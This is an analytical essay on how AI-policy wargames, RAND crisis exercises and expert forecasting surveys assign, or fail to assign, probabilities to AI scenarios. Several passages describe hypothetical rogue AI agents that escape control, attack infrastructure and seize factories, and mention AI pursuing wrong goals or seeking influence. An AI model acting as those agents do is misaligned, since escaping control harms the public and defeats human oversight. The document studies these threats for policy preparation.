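At first the game had few rules. Players chose their own roles and could try anything, and the facilitator decided the outcome. Avin and colleagues then developed a more structured version for eight players. Four play the presidents and defence chiefs of the United States and China. The other four play the chief executives and AI laboratory heads of Alphabet, which owns Google, and Tencent, a Chinese technology company.

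Each turn stands for one or two years. A game usually has four to eight turns, so it covers 4 to 16 years. At the start of a turn, the facilitator tells the players how the world has changed. The players negotiate, and then each organisation decides what to do in public and in secret. An organisation might regulate an industry, spy on a rival or hire away its researchers. The facilitator decides how these actions turn out, sometimes using a random number.

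AI research follows stricter rules. Each organisation has a limited number of units of "talent", which it divides between research and products. Research moves along a "technology tree", in which players must make progress on earlier technologies before they can start on later ones. Players roll one die for every unit of talent on a project, and the result determines whether the project succeeds. A separate score, "world chaos", tracks global instability, including the side effects of AI.

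After the last turn, the facilitator reveals any secrets. The players then discuss how well they met their own goals, what surprised them, and where they disagreed with a ruling.

### The odds built into the rules

Avin and colleagues attach no probabilities to the futures that come out of the game, but the dice contain some. Suppose that a laboratory puts three dice on research every turn and advances by one technology if any of them shows a six. Its chance of advancing in a given turn is:

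1 − (5/6)³ = 42%

If a five is also good enough, the chance is 1 − (4/6)³, or 70%. The table shows how likely the laboratory is to get through four technologies before the game ends. (These dice rules are invented, but any real ones would have a similar effect.)

| A die succeeds on | Chance of an advance per turn | Four advances in a 4-turn game | Four advances in an 8-turn game |
|---|---|---|---|
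| 6 | 42% | 3% | 46% |
| 5 or 6 | 70% | 25% | 94% |

A designer can therefore move the chance of very advanced AI from 3% to 94% by changing two rules, neither of which looks like a forecast. The end date also depends on the length of a turn. Eight turns that start in 2026 end in 2034 if each stands for one year, and in 2042 if each stands for two.

The facilitator's rulings also imply probabilities, though nobody writes them down. In a game held in Cambridge, three players played the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union, and the facilitator decided how technology progressed and what the players' actions achieved. The game's story ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1%, reports that someone had built AGI, and China preparing to found a small city on Mars. The unemployment figure rested on the facilitator's judgement, though the decimal point makes it look like the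 output of an economic model.

Players are also told to choose actions that are realistic but not too cautious. As a rule of thumb, one action in ten should be one that the player gives only a 10% chance of happening. This is sensible, because players who always chose the most likely action would produce few surprises. But if eight players each took one action per turn for six turns, about five of their 48 actions would be unlikely. The resulting history, like any detailed story, is very improbable, so a single game shows only one of an enormous range of possible histories.

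Avin and colleagues admit that they sped up the timeline, partly because rapid change makes a more dramatic game and because nobody could realistically act out the politics of 2050 or 2100. They also thought that decision-makers needed the practice if AI might transform the world within decades. They tell players about this bias after every game, but someone who only hears about a game second-hand may never learn of it.

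### Who or what produced the patterns?

Avin and colleagues found the early, unstructured games too varied to show clear patterns. They found several patterns in a small number of structured games. In almost all of these games, players spent everything they could on ever more advanced AI, even when they were unsure of its value and earlier advances had caused trouble.

The rules may explain much of the racing. Players can use talent only for research or products, so a player who wants to slow down has few options. The designers also made talent scarce, partly to create rivalry, because they think conflict makes players more inventive. A race was therefore likely whoever played. A fair test would be to change one rule, for instance by letting players use talent to reduce world chaos, and check whether they still raced. Avin and colleagues report no such comparison. The unstructured games don't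 provide one because their roles, players and starting points also varied.

They also found that cooperation on AI safety seemed to benefit everyone and was often necessary for a good outcome. How necessary it is depends on how dangerous the rules and the facilitator make uncontrolled AI. We can learn more from the conditions that helped players reach agreements, because these emerged from the players' own bargaining. Agreements were easier to reach when players were already inclined to cooperate, when cooperation began early, or when players recognised a common threat, such as a dangerous system close to completion. People who volunteer for a game about AI policy may be more inclined to cooperate than real presidents.

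The players' knowledge also limits the results. Many had some idea of what an American president wants and can do, but far fewer knew this about the technology executives and heads of AI laboratories who make up half of the roles. When AI produced many new options, some players chose at random or took the first one that seemed good enough. Avin and colleagues thought the game's design partly caused this, but that real leaders might be overwhelmed in the same way. Both explanations are plausible, and these games don't provide a way to separate them.

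Later, facilitators who had overseen 43 games across four years reported similar themes: AI races are destabilising, international cooperation is crucial for avoiding catastrophe, companies and governments want different things, and AI capabilities may change rapidly. They rightly presented these as lessons about a simulated world. The last is hardly a finding, since the designers had deliberately sped up the timeline. The evidence is also weaker than the number of games suggests, because the facilitators had helped decide what happened in them.

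More games would not solve this problem. Suppose 22 of the 43 games had ended in disaster. If each game were an independent draw, the usual 95% margin of error would put the underlying rate of disaster between about 36% and 66%. But that would be the rate for this game, with its dice and facilitators. A thousand more games would narrow the range but would not make it a better estimate of the real risk.

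One player's temperament can affect the outcome. After a similar game, one participant thought the Chinese side could have been bolder, and wanted to play again to see whether China could win by pushing for a deal earlier.

### RAND's crisis exercises

RAND's exercises give players much less control over events. Each one starts from a fixed crisis, and players say what the US government should do about it. The format is called "The Day After". RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes an older use of it, and RAND researchers had applied it to the spread of nuclear weapons before that. Girven, who works on the AI series, counts 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, with more than 1,400 player hours (a two-hour run with ten players counts as 20). A later page, RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*, puts the number of runs in the hundreds.

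A RAND exercise lasts two hours, needs no preparation and has 10 to 16 players. In the usual version, they act as the senior officials who advise the president on national security, and the facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. The crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future, and players assume that politics and technology are otherwise much as they are today. RAND writes the second of the two turns beforehand, so the crisis develops the same way whatever the players recommend in the first. The starting event in effect has a probability of 100%, like the recession in the Fed's stress test.

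RAND publishes its results in a series of reports titled *Infinite Potential*. One report (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) covers four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. In the first turn, a cyberattack on self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. A week later, players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried it out. The agents have spread around the world and begun to take over factories, and their motives are unknown.

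The players' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered it an act of war and wanted a forceful response, including steps to stop China from moving against Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and cooperate closely with it at the same time, so players asked for a much faster way to trace AI-enabled attacks.

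The scenario withheld the attacker's identity and invited players to discuss it, so they were almost certain to say that it mattered. It was less predictable that the best responses to different possible attackers would be incompatible. That result is useful for policy because it shows what harm a wrong guess about the attacker could do.

Players in all four runs also wanted a way to shut down selected machines and a back channel to China about rogue AI. This agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if only 70% of such groups would ask for something, all four would still ask for it about a quarter of the time. The groups also differed a good deal in makeup. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former officials and the rest were analysts, but one group of 12 had a single official and nine junior analysts. RAND's notetakers also recorded needs that the discussion only implied,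 so the final list partly reflects their interpretation.

In another scenario, Two Moonshots, China begins a $200 billion programme to build AGIs within 12 months. An American company then claims to have reached AGI and asks the government for help. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that across six runs, the players' advice followed from what they already believed. Those who thought the first country to get AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted aggressive action, even if that meant bypassing normal government procedures. Those who worried more about the danger to humanity were willing to give up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with China. A government that repeated this exercise with different advisers might well get the opposite recommendation.

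In the Viral Uplift scenario, a virus designed with AI is accidentally released and causes a pandemic. In *Infinite Potential*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran the scenario ten times with 119 participants, whose highest priority was better surveillance and early warning of biological threats. This conclusion is more robust than most because early warning would also help against a natural virus.

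Some findings recur in exercises with quite different plots, such as governments' need for cooperation from AI companies. Players in Robot Insurgency thought the government would depend on companies to understand the AI it was facing, and players in Two Moonshots wanted a framework for working with those companies. In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues found that governments had to rely on whatever the developer chose to tell them. RAND designed all these exercises, so they are not independent, but no single plot or group of players can explain the result.

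Smith and colleagues plan versions of Robot Insurgency with different conditions, but RAND has not yet reported on any. For example, players might be able to trace the attack quickly, or critical infrastructure might be better protected. If players who could trace the attack still ended up divided over China, faster tracing would be less valuable than the first four groups believed. Intelligence Rising lacks this kind of comparison.

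### From probabilities to possibilities

Games and worst-case scenarios became popular in security policy partly because estimates of probability had failed. Montgomery and Nelson (2020), in their Brookings Institution paper *The Rise of the Futurists*, examine what planners gain and lose from this change. In the traditional method, an analyst lists possible events, estimates the probability and impact of each, and chooses the action with the best expected result. This works badly when people round small probabilities down to zero. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, American agencies did not act on warnings that terrorists might use aircraft as weapons, because they thought such a plot very unlikely. The method also overlooks any event that isn't on the list.

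RAND's exercises use what the sociologist Lee Clarke calls "possibilistic" thinking, in which people assume that an event happens and consider what its effects would be. Nobody can dismiss the event as improbable, and writers can include events that have never occurred.

Montgomery and Nelson warn that planning with scenarios brings its own errors. Planners may fix on the first scenario they see and judge everything else by it. Frightening scenarios can make people ignore probability altogether, and Tversky and Kahneman showed that detailed ones seem likelier than they are. Planners may also neglect ordinary dangers because they are focused on exotic ones. In 1960, 90% of RAND's nuclear war scenarios began with a surprise attack on the United States, although such an attack was very unlikely. Preparing for one meant keeping missiles ready to launch at short notice, which made an accidental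 war more likely. A later example is the "one percent doctrine", under which American officials treated even a 1% chance that a threat was real as a certainty. Montgomery and Nelson connect this doctrine with the fixation on Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction.

A game may strengthen these effects, because players experience the crisis in the first person. Spending two hours fighting a rogue AI could easily make a rogue AI seem more likely. To check for this, organisers could ask players to estimate the probability before and after the game, and then tell them about any change.

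Montgomery and Nelson recommend using varied scenarios that stay close to existing technology and politics. RAND does both to some extent, with nine scenarios set in a world much like the present, although an official who plays only one may still fixate on it. But AI changes quickly, and a writer who strictly followed the advice to avoid machine-learning methods that do not exist yet would have struggled in 2020 to describe the AI of 2026. Robot Insurgency might have looked exotic when RAND first ran it in spring 2025. It looks less exotic now that OpenAI's agents have hacked Hugging Face, although they attacked one company rather than the world's infrastructure.

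### Gaps in preparation

RAND's stated purpose in effect answers much of this criticism. Smith and colleagues expect US policy on AGI to develop mostly in response to crises, because AGI's effects are too uncertain for the government to legislate for all of them in advance. They run the exercises to find out which information, capabilities and plans officials would lack in a crisis, not to estimate how likely the crisis is.

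Montgomery and Nelson accept that games can do this. They praise Dark Winter, a 2001 exercise about a smallpox attack, which showed that hospitals could not cope with a surge of patients and that state and federal authorities would clash. The fictional attack mattered little, because hospitals really were short of capacity.

A single game can reveal a gap in planning, so the small number of runs matters less here than it does for patterns of behaviour. In Robot Insurgency, players did not know which infrastructure was most vulnerable or how to disconnect it safely. Someone still has to check whether the government has a plan for this, because most of the players were analysts who had done no preparation and may not have known about work inside government. A game can also reveal only gaps related to its plot.

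Players called some proposals "no-regret" because the measures would help no matter who had launched the attack. These included strengthening cyberdefences and isolating data centres that might be compromised. The label applies only once an attack has begun, because a government that prepares for an attack that never comes may regret the money it spent.

A back channel to China would cost very little, so a president could approve one without knowing how likely a rogue AI is. Players also wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care, which would be far more expensive. To decide how much to spend on them, the government would need at least a rough estimate of how likely such a crisis is, and the exercises were not designed to provide one.

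## Asking experts how likely each AI scenario is

RAND's exercises don't supply rough probabilities, but two research teams have tried to get them for AI scenarios by asking experts. One team asked experts to rate the components of many possible scenarios, without setting a date. The other wrote three scenarios for 2030 and asked how likely each was.

### Rating the ingredients

Kilian, Ventura and Bailey took the first approach in *Examining the differential risk from high-level artificial intelligence and the question of control* (2023). Their survey covered 15 factors, including how fast AI improves, who develops it first and how countries compete over it. Each factor had three or four possible values, called conditions, 49 in all. Participants rated the likelihood of each condition on a five-step scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The researchers combined these likelihood ratings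 with impact ratings to sort the conditions into classes and build scenarios from them. This is morphological analysis on a far larger scale than GO-Science's, since the 15 factors can combine in about 45 million ways.

One aim was to find dangerous paths that get little attention, such as a slow erosion of human decision-making. The paper reported more confidence in a scenario with many interacting AI systems than in one with a single powerful agent. It also reported heightened concern about AI that pursues the wrong goals or seeks influence.

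Experts who rate the ingredients of a scenario one at a time aren't swayed by a vivid story, but their ratings don't show how likely any combination is. Suppose they give a 30% chance that advanced AI is widely shared and a 60% chance of a military arms race. The chance of both could be anywhere from zero to 30%, depending on whether an arms race makes governments restrict access to their AI.

The conditions also overlapped, so the ratings for one factor didn't have to add up to 100%. A participant could rate all four levels of AI capability an "even chance", which would add up to about 200%. The instructions gave two conflicting sets of percentages for the verbal ratings. "Very likely" meant 80 to 95% in one set and 91 to 100% in the other.

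### Why nobody can score an undated rating

The instructions first asked participants to think of an uncertain year between 2030 and 2100. The instructions then gave a rough range of 2030 to 2070, with no hard cutoff at 2070, and described the project as "timeframe agnostic".

This matters because the same belief can produce very different ratings. Suppose three experts all think that an event has a 2% chance of happening each year from 2027 on, but each has a different end date in mind:

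| End date in the expert's mind | Chance by then | Rating on the survey's first scale |
|---|---|---|
| 2040 | 25% | Somewhat unlikely |
| 2070 | 59% | Even chance |
| 2100 | 78% | Somewhat likely |

The experts agree completely, but their ratings make them appear to disagree. The ratings also can't be scored later. If the event hasn't happened by 2050, an expert who called it likely can say that it is still to come, because the question sets no deadline.

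Participants also had to assume that AI could become radically transformative this century and that no other catastrophe would interfere. Their ratings are therefore conditional on these assumptions, and most would not apply if such AI never arrived.

The researchers said plainly that they were exploring scenarios, not forecasting, so none of this is a mistake given their aim. A list of neglected dangers can be useful even if nobody knows the odds. But the ratings don't help a planner decide whether to act this decade or in the 2050s.

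### Three descriptions of 2030

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asked experts about scenarios for a fixed date. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced the institute's panel, LEAP, which answers questions about AI every month for three years. Its experts are computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

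A separate survey by some of the same researchers used three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. This table is drawn from the summary by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*:

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of AI | Capable assistant | Effective collaborator | Better than people at most mental and physical tasks |
| Research | Reviews the literature as well as a capable PhD student | Automated labs make rapid advances in solar cells | Years of work take months or even days |
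| Freelance software jobs | Half of those that take a person a day | Almost all of those that take five days | Better than every freelancer |
| Robots | Unload dishwashers in some homes | Wash dishes as fast as people | Help in any home or factory |

An ability counts only if AI can do the work as cheaply and reliably as people do today. The scenarios describe what AI can do but don't specify how widely people use it.

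GO-Science expected the real future to mix elements of its scenarios, which makes it hard to say afterwards whether any one of them happened. The Institute therefore asked which description a panel of experts would pick in 2030 as the best overall match. Polling such a panel in 2030 would make it possible to score the forecasts.

### A percentage of what?

*Introducing LEAP*, which announced the first results in 2025, said that experts gave slow progress a 28% chance and rapid progress a 23% chance. But *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that the question had asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario, rather than how likely each scenario was.

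A share of votes is not a probability. An expert who is certain that the panel will split 50% for moderate, 30% for slow and 20% for rapid would answer 20% for rapid progress while thinking it has no chance of winning the most votes. The Institute changed its wording, and in the version that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. Citing the 23% as the chance of rapid progress repeats the original error.

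Karger and colleagues asked for probabilities properly. They surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work in AI companies or AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. LEAP then put a shorter version of the survey to 231 experts, 55 superforecasters and 706 members of the public in February and early March. The table gives the median probabilities, with the earlier survey first. (Medians need not add up to 100%.)

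| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 40% → 25% | 50% → 50% | 10% → 20% |
| AI industry and policy experts | 30% → 20% | 50% → 55% | 15% → 23% |
| Superforecasters | 41% → 26% | 46% → 54% | 10% → 15% |
| General public | 30% → 28% | 45% → 49% | 19% → 20% |

One group of economists gave rapid progress twice the probability that a different group had given it a few months earlier. Some economists may have raised their estimates in that time, since AI was advancing quickly, but Karger and colleagues say that the makeup of the samples could also explain the gap.

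Experts disagreed widely around these medians. In the earlier survey, a quarter of economists gave slow progress a probability below about 17%, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. Only 147 of the 4,866 experts invited, or about 3%, finished the survey, partly because it took eight hours on average. Those who finished gave their answers much more thought than people give most polls, but they may also think about AI differently from those who didn't.

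### What each scenario would mean for the economy

The economists also forecast the American economy under each scenario. In the climate dispute, O'Neill estimated outcomes within each storyline and left the probabilities of the storylines blank. Karger and colleagues filled in both:

| Economists' forecasts | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | No scenario assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% | |
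| Yearly growth, 2045–49 | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 2.5% |
| Adults in the labour force, 2050 | 59.2% | 57.0% | 55.0% | 58.3% |
| Workers' share of output, 2050 | 52% | 50% | 45% | 50% |
| Unemployment, 2050 | 5% | 6% | 6% | 5% |

The growth figures fit together reasonably well. Weighting the three scenarios by their probabilities gives:

0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.8 + 0.140 × 3.5 = 2.6%

This is close to the 2.5% that economists gave without assuming a scenario. If the chance of rapid progress were 50% and the chances of the other two scenarios shrank in proportion, expected growth would rise only to about 3.0%. On these forecasts, it hardly matters to a finance ministry which scenario is more likely.

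That conclusion depends on the economists being right about what rapid progress would do, and they were far from sure. Karger and colleagues measured the sources of variance in the pooled forecasts of growth up to 2030. Disagreement about which scenario would happen accounted for 0.3% of the variance, and disagreement about growth within a scenario for 16.1%. Nearly all the rest came from each forecaster's own uncertainty. Agreeing on how fast AI will improve would therefore settle little of the dispute about the economy.

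The split may exaggerate how much the economists disagreed about economics. Two economists who both assumed rapid progress could have pictured different AI abilities, such as brilliant software with clumsy robots, and the method would count this as a disagreement about economics. The survey also displayed past growth prominently, which may have pulled forecasts towards it. AI industry and policy experts expected 5.3% growth by 2050 under rapid progress, well above the economists' 3.5%.

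Participants also judged six policies. Economists thought that subsidised retraining would slightly raise growth and the share of adults in the labour force, and 72% supported it. Only 14% supported a government job guarantee, compared with 57% of the public, although economists expected it to increase the labour force more than any other policy. Participants estimated the policies' effects under rapid progress, but said only whether they supported each policy in general. The results therefore don't show whether economists would support a job guarantee if millions of people had already lost their jobs.

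Forecasts of harm differ much more between scenarios than the growth forecasts do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), LEAP's experts estimated the chance that AI causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. Their median was 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100 with slow progress, and 1% and 10% with rapid progress. The Institute describes the difference as roughly fivefold, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 it is about twelvefold.

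Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to use it. The same survey included a more practical question about losses from cybercrime reported to the FBI, which were nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median expert expected losses of $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress was slow and $70 billion if it was rapid. An agency could sensibly plan for losses to double in either scenario, however likely it thinks each one is.

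### An AGI date with a condition attached

In spring 2026, LEAP asked whether most of its panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and if so, when. It defined AGI strictly, as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as a person. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree by then. If they did, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

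A headline that experts expect AGI by 2050 drops the condition. The year 2050 is the halfway point only among the futures in which the panel does recognise AGI this century. To get the overall chance, multiply by 80%:

| By the end of | Chance if the panel recognises AGI before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

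If the overall chance rises evenly between 2050 and 2065, it reaches 50% in about 2057. This is approximate, because it comes from multiplying group medians rather than combining each expert's own two answers. Reporting the 2050 median without its condition gives a date about seven years too early. The Institute's own heading makes this mistake easy, because it gives 2050 as the median without saying that the date assumes AGI arrives this century.

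The question is also about what panelists will agree on, and they could agree later or earlier than the technology warrants. Relying on their agreement makes the question possible to score, but a reader interested in the technology has to allow for the difference between the two.

### How the descriptions shape the answers

People tend to judge a future more likely when they see it broken into several detailed versions. In his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies expert prediction and co-wrote the economic survey, described experiments in which experts worked through detailed scenarios for the futures of Canada and Japan. The probabilities they gave afterwards added up to more than 100%. Each scenario made its outcome easier to imagine, much as an added cause does in the conjunction fallacy.

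Karger and colleagues checked that each person's three probabilities added up to 100%, which rules out the crudest form of this error. But the choice of descriptions can still affect the answers. If they had split the rapid scenario in two, one with excellent robots and one without, participants might well have given the two a higher combined probability than they gave the original. The Kilian survey had no such check, so its 49 ratings could all be too high.

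A second distortion comes from futures that match none of the descriptions. The critic on the Effective Altruism Forum thought that even the slow scenario was extremely ambitious. If AI stalled, panelists would still have to choose "slow" as the nearest match. The median probability of about 25% for slow progress therefore includes futures in which AI falls short of the slow scenario. The OECD wrote a separate scenario for a stall but thought the future too uncertain to assign probabilities, so neither exercise provides a probability for a stall.

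The rapid scenario has the same problem at the other end. In February 2026 the median expert gave it a 20% chance by the end of 2030. LEAP's spring answers also put the chance that the panel recognises AGI at about 20%, but by 2039. The rapid scenario's AI, which outdoes people at most mental and physical tasks as cheaply as they do them, sounds close to AGI. The AGI definition is stricter in some ways, because it covers every non-physical occupation, but a nine-year gap is large. Some experts probably counted futures as "rapid" that wouldn't fully match the scenario but would be closer to it than to "moderate".

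### Has the panel been too cautious?

Early evidence suggests that experts have underestimated how quickly AI would improve, at least on tests. For example, they forecast a 50% chance that AI would reach a particular FrontierMath result by 2030, but it appears to have passed that result by September 2026.

LEAP also asked about METR's 80% task horizon for software. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the best result was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, superforecasters expected 3.5 and the public expected 3. On 8 May, as the Forecasting Research Institute noted, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours, which was already above the public's year-end forecast and close to the experts'.

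The longer forecast looks stranger because it implies much slower progress. The median expert gave even odds that AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030. Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of 2026 means task length doubles about every seven months, which was the long-run trend, but going from 3.4 hours to eight over the next four years means it doubles only about every 39 months. The experts either expected a severe slowdown from 2027 or did not compare their two answers.

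Their February answers were quite different. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days. The median expert gave slow progress only a 24% chance, which leaves about a three-in-four chance of moderate progress or better. Someone who believes that should be very confident that AI will be able to do eight-hour tasks. Part of the difference may be that METR's tasks are not freelance jobs, and that panelists could choose "moderate" because of progress elsewhere. But many panelists probably judged the scenario by their general impression of it and the benchmark by its numbers.

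The panel may be too cautious on some questions but not on others. The benchmark questions are the first to be resolved, and they measure the kind of work at which AI improves fastest. Forecasts about robots, jobs or growth could still prove too high. A planner might reasonably raise the panel's 20% probability of rapid progress somewhat, but has little basis for choosing a new figure.

### Joining scenarios to questions that can be scored

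In a 2020 article for *Foreign Affairs*, J. Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock argued that scenario planners and forecasters need each other. Planners can use scenarios to work out which futures matter, but they need another way to tell which one is approaching. Forecasts can be scored for accuracy, although a single question is often too narrow to guide a strategy. Scoblic and Tetlock proposed writing a cluster of short-term questions for each scenario, so that the answers show which way events are heading.

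A later RAND report makes a similar case for AI. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, say that officials have underused forecasts partly because forecasts don't show how a decision would change the outcome. They recommend conditional questions, such as how AI timelines would change under different investment or diplomatic policies. (Language models wrote most of the report's first draft, and researchers directed, checked and revised it.)

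Here is how a single question from such a cluster could work. Suppose the chances of slow, moderate and rapid progress are 30%, 50% and 20%. Experts then estimate how likely AI is to complete week-long software jobs reliably by the end of 2027 under each scenario, and say 10%, 40% and 80%. The overall chance of that result is:

0.30 × 10% + 0.50 × 40% + 0.20 × 80% = 39%

Once the answer is in, Bayes' rule gives new probabilities for the scenarios:

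| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| If AI can do the jobs | 8% | 51% | 41% |
| If it can't | 44% | 49% | 7% |

These figures are invented, but the effect is general. The answer to one well-chosen question can double the probability of rapid progress or cut it by two-thirds, three years before the scenario's end date. GO-Science left officials to find indicators like this for themselves. Scoring the experts' 39% forecast at the end of 2027 would also show which of them deserve more trust.

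In an early attempt, the forecasting site Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with risks from AI, wrote four scenarios set in 2030 and then held a workshop to forecast questions about AI risk and policy. About 20 people took part, but on average only five or six answered each question, so one person changing their mind could move a median noticeably. *AI Risk and Policy Forecasts from Metaculus and FLI* warns readers not to treat the results as fully authoritative.

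The wording of the questions matters just as much. LEAP's experts gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute ruled that this did not count, because the models had already been released. The ruling follows the question as written, but an official who wanted to know whether governments would intervene would count the suspension.

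## Choosing policies from scenarios, with and without probabilities

A rough forecast can be good enough for a decision that does not depend on the exact number. Suppose a government can act now against the dangers of fast AI progress, or wait. The costs below are invented, in billions of pounds, and include both the price of the policy and any harm that still happens:

| | Slow progress | Fast progress |
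|---|---|---|
| Act now | 3 | 10 |
| Wait | 0 | 40 |

If p is the chance of fast progress, the expected costs are:

Act now: 3 × (1 − p) + 10 × p = 3 + 7p

Wait: 40p

Acting costs less on average when p is above 3/33, or about 9%. A minister who puts the chance at 15% and one who puts it at 60% should both act, so they don't need to agree on the probability. In the Forecasting Research Institute's surveys, the group medians for rapid progress by 2030 ranged from 10% to 23%. All of these are above the threshold, though the lowest is only just above it.

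Suppose that acting would cost £15 billion if progress is slow, perhaps because the policy would block useful products. The expected cost of acting becomes 15 − 5p, and the threshold rises to 15/45, or one third. Waiting is now the better choice under every one of those medians, but acting is better under Daniel Kokotajlo's January 2026 forecast, which had a median date for AGI of the end of 2030. The government has to decide which experts to believe, because acting costs about £4.7 billion more than waiting on average if the chance of fast progress is 23%, and £7.5 billion less if it is 50%.

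The threshold also depends on people's values. Someone who puts the harm from waiting at 20 instead of 40 should act in the first example only if the chance of fast progress is above 23%. Two people who accept the same forecast can reasonably choose differently, as Sarma and colleagues point out in their RAND review of AGI forecasting.

We can therefore treat a conclusion drawn from scenarios as general enough for a specific policy if every probability that a serious forecaster might defend leads to the same choice. The first policy narrowly passes this test, and the second fails.

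### The probability hidden in the regret rule

National Grid's regret rule picks the option with the smallest worst-case regret, which is acting in both examples. Acting has a worst-case regret of 3 in the first example and 15 in the second, while waiting has a worst-case regret of 30 in both.

With two options and two scenarios, the regret rule always gives the same answer as treating each scenario as 50% likely, even though it doesn't explicitly use probabilities. The threshold for acting is the probability of fast progress above which acting has the lower expected regret. It equals the regret of acting if progress is slow, divided by the sum of that regret and the regret of not acting if progress is fast. In the second example that is 15 ÷ (15 + 30), or one third. The regret rule favours acting whenever the first regret is smaller than the second, which is when the threshold is below one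 half.

In the second example, a planner who thinks fast progress has a 20% chance but still uses the rule will spend £6 billion more on average than one who waits. That extra cost may be acceptable if everyone agreed to the rule beforehand, but it isn't worth paying if the planner chose the rule only to avoid stating the 20% estimate.

### Robust decision making

Risk managers often use scenarios only for the first stage of their work. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) reviews techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. It recommends scenario analysis for finding risks, structured rounds of expert forecasts for judging each risk's likelihood, and tables of likelihood against consequence for deciding whether to address it.

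Robust decision making starts with the policies and considers likelihood last. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) applied it to the question of how to keep economic growth from ruining the environment during the 21st century. They listed what governments could do, what governments could not control, how to judge the results, and how all of these might affect one another. They then turned the list into a computer model that could generate a very large number of scenarios.

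Their policies sped up "decoupling", the rate at which economies cut the pollution caused by each unit of output. One policy, Slight Speed-Up, added one percentage point a year to this rate in both rich and poor countries. The team tested it in 121 combinations of economic growth and decoupling, calculating its regret against 15 alternatives in each. The policy did well almost everywhere on a development index for rich countries, but on an index that covered the whole world and counted the environment, it failed badly in futures where the economy grew too fast for decoupling to offset.

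A much stronger policy, Crash Effort, worked in futures where Slight Speed-Up failed, but it wasted money in futures where the problem would largely have gone away without it. The team then used a computer to search for the worst futures for each of the 16 policies, and found that every policy failed badly in a wide range of futures.

So the team replaced fixed efforts with pollution milestones, which governments would try to reach by adjusting their policies every year. The computer found futures in which this also failed, so the team added a limit on cost. *Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005) describes this limit as a safety valve, which ensures that emissions fall without the cuts becoming too expensive. The new policy performed well across a wide range of futures by all four of the team's measures. RAND colleagues then invented surprises that broke with current trends,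 and the team tested the policy against them.

Even this policy did badly in a few futures. Lempert and colleagues describe choosing not to protect against them as a wager. Probability becomes useful again here. As in the climate dispute, officials only have to judge whether the bad futures are likely enough to justify paying for protection.

The exercise also shows the risk of testing a policy on only a handful of scenarios. The team borrowed three from the Global Scenarios Group, including Barbarization, in which the world declines. The Slight Speed-Up policy did well in all three and even turned Barbarization into a fairly ordinary future. But when the team slightly changed the assumptions behind Barbarization, the same policy failed catastrophically. An AI policy that passes all five of GO-Science's scenarios could have the same weakness, and testing it on those five alone wouldn't reveal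 it.

### The missing model

Robust decision making needs a model that connects policies to outcomes, and AI scenarios mostly lack one. The model does not have to predict the future accurately. The 2003 team adapted a fairly simple model called Wonderland and said its analysis was not detailed enough to support real recommendations. But Wonderland could calculate how an extra percentage point of decoupling would affect income and death rates, and could repeat such calculations thousands of times.

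GO-Science and the OECD describe their AI futures in words and scores, so a computer cannot calculate how a new law would change them. The AI Futures Project's simulation can produce thousands of possible arrival dates for an automated coder, but it does not estimate how much harm a safety audit would prevent. According to Sarma and colleagues, no model with tested parameters links AI's capabilities to its effects on society. Even the first step, linking AI's success on coding tests to the productivity of real programmers, has proved difficult.

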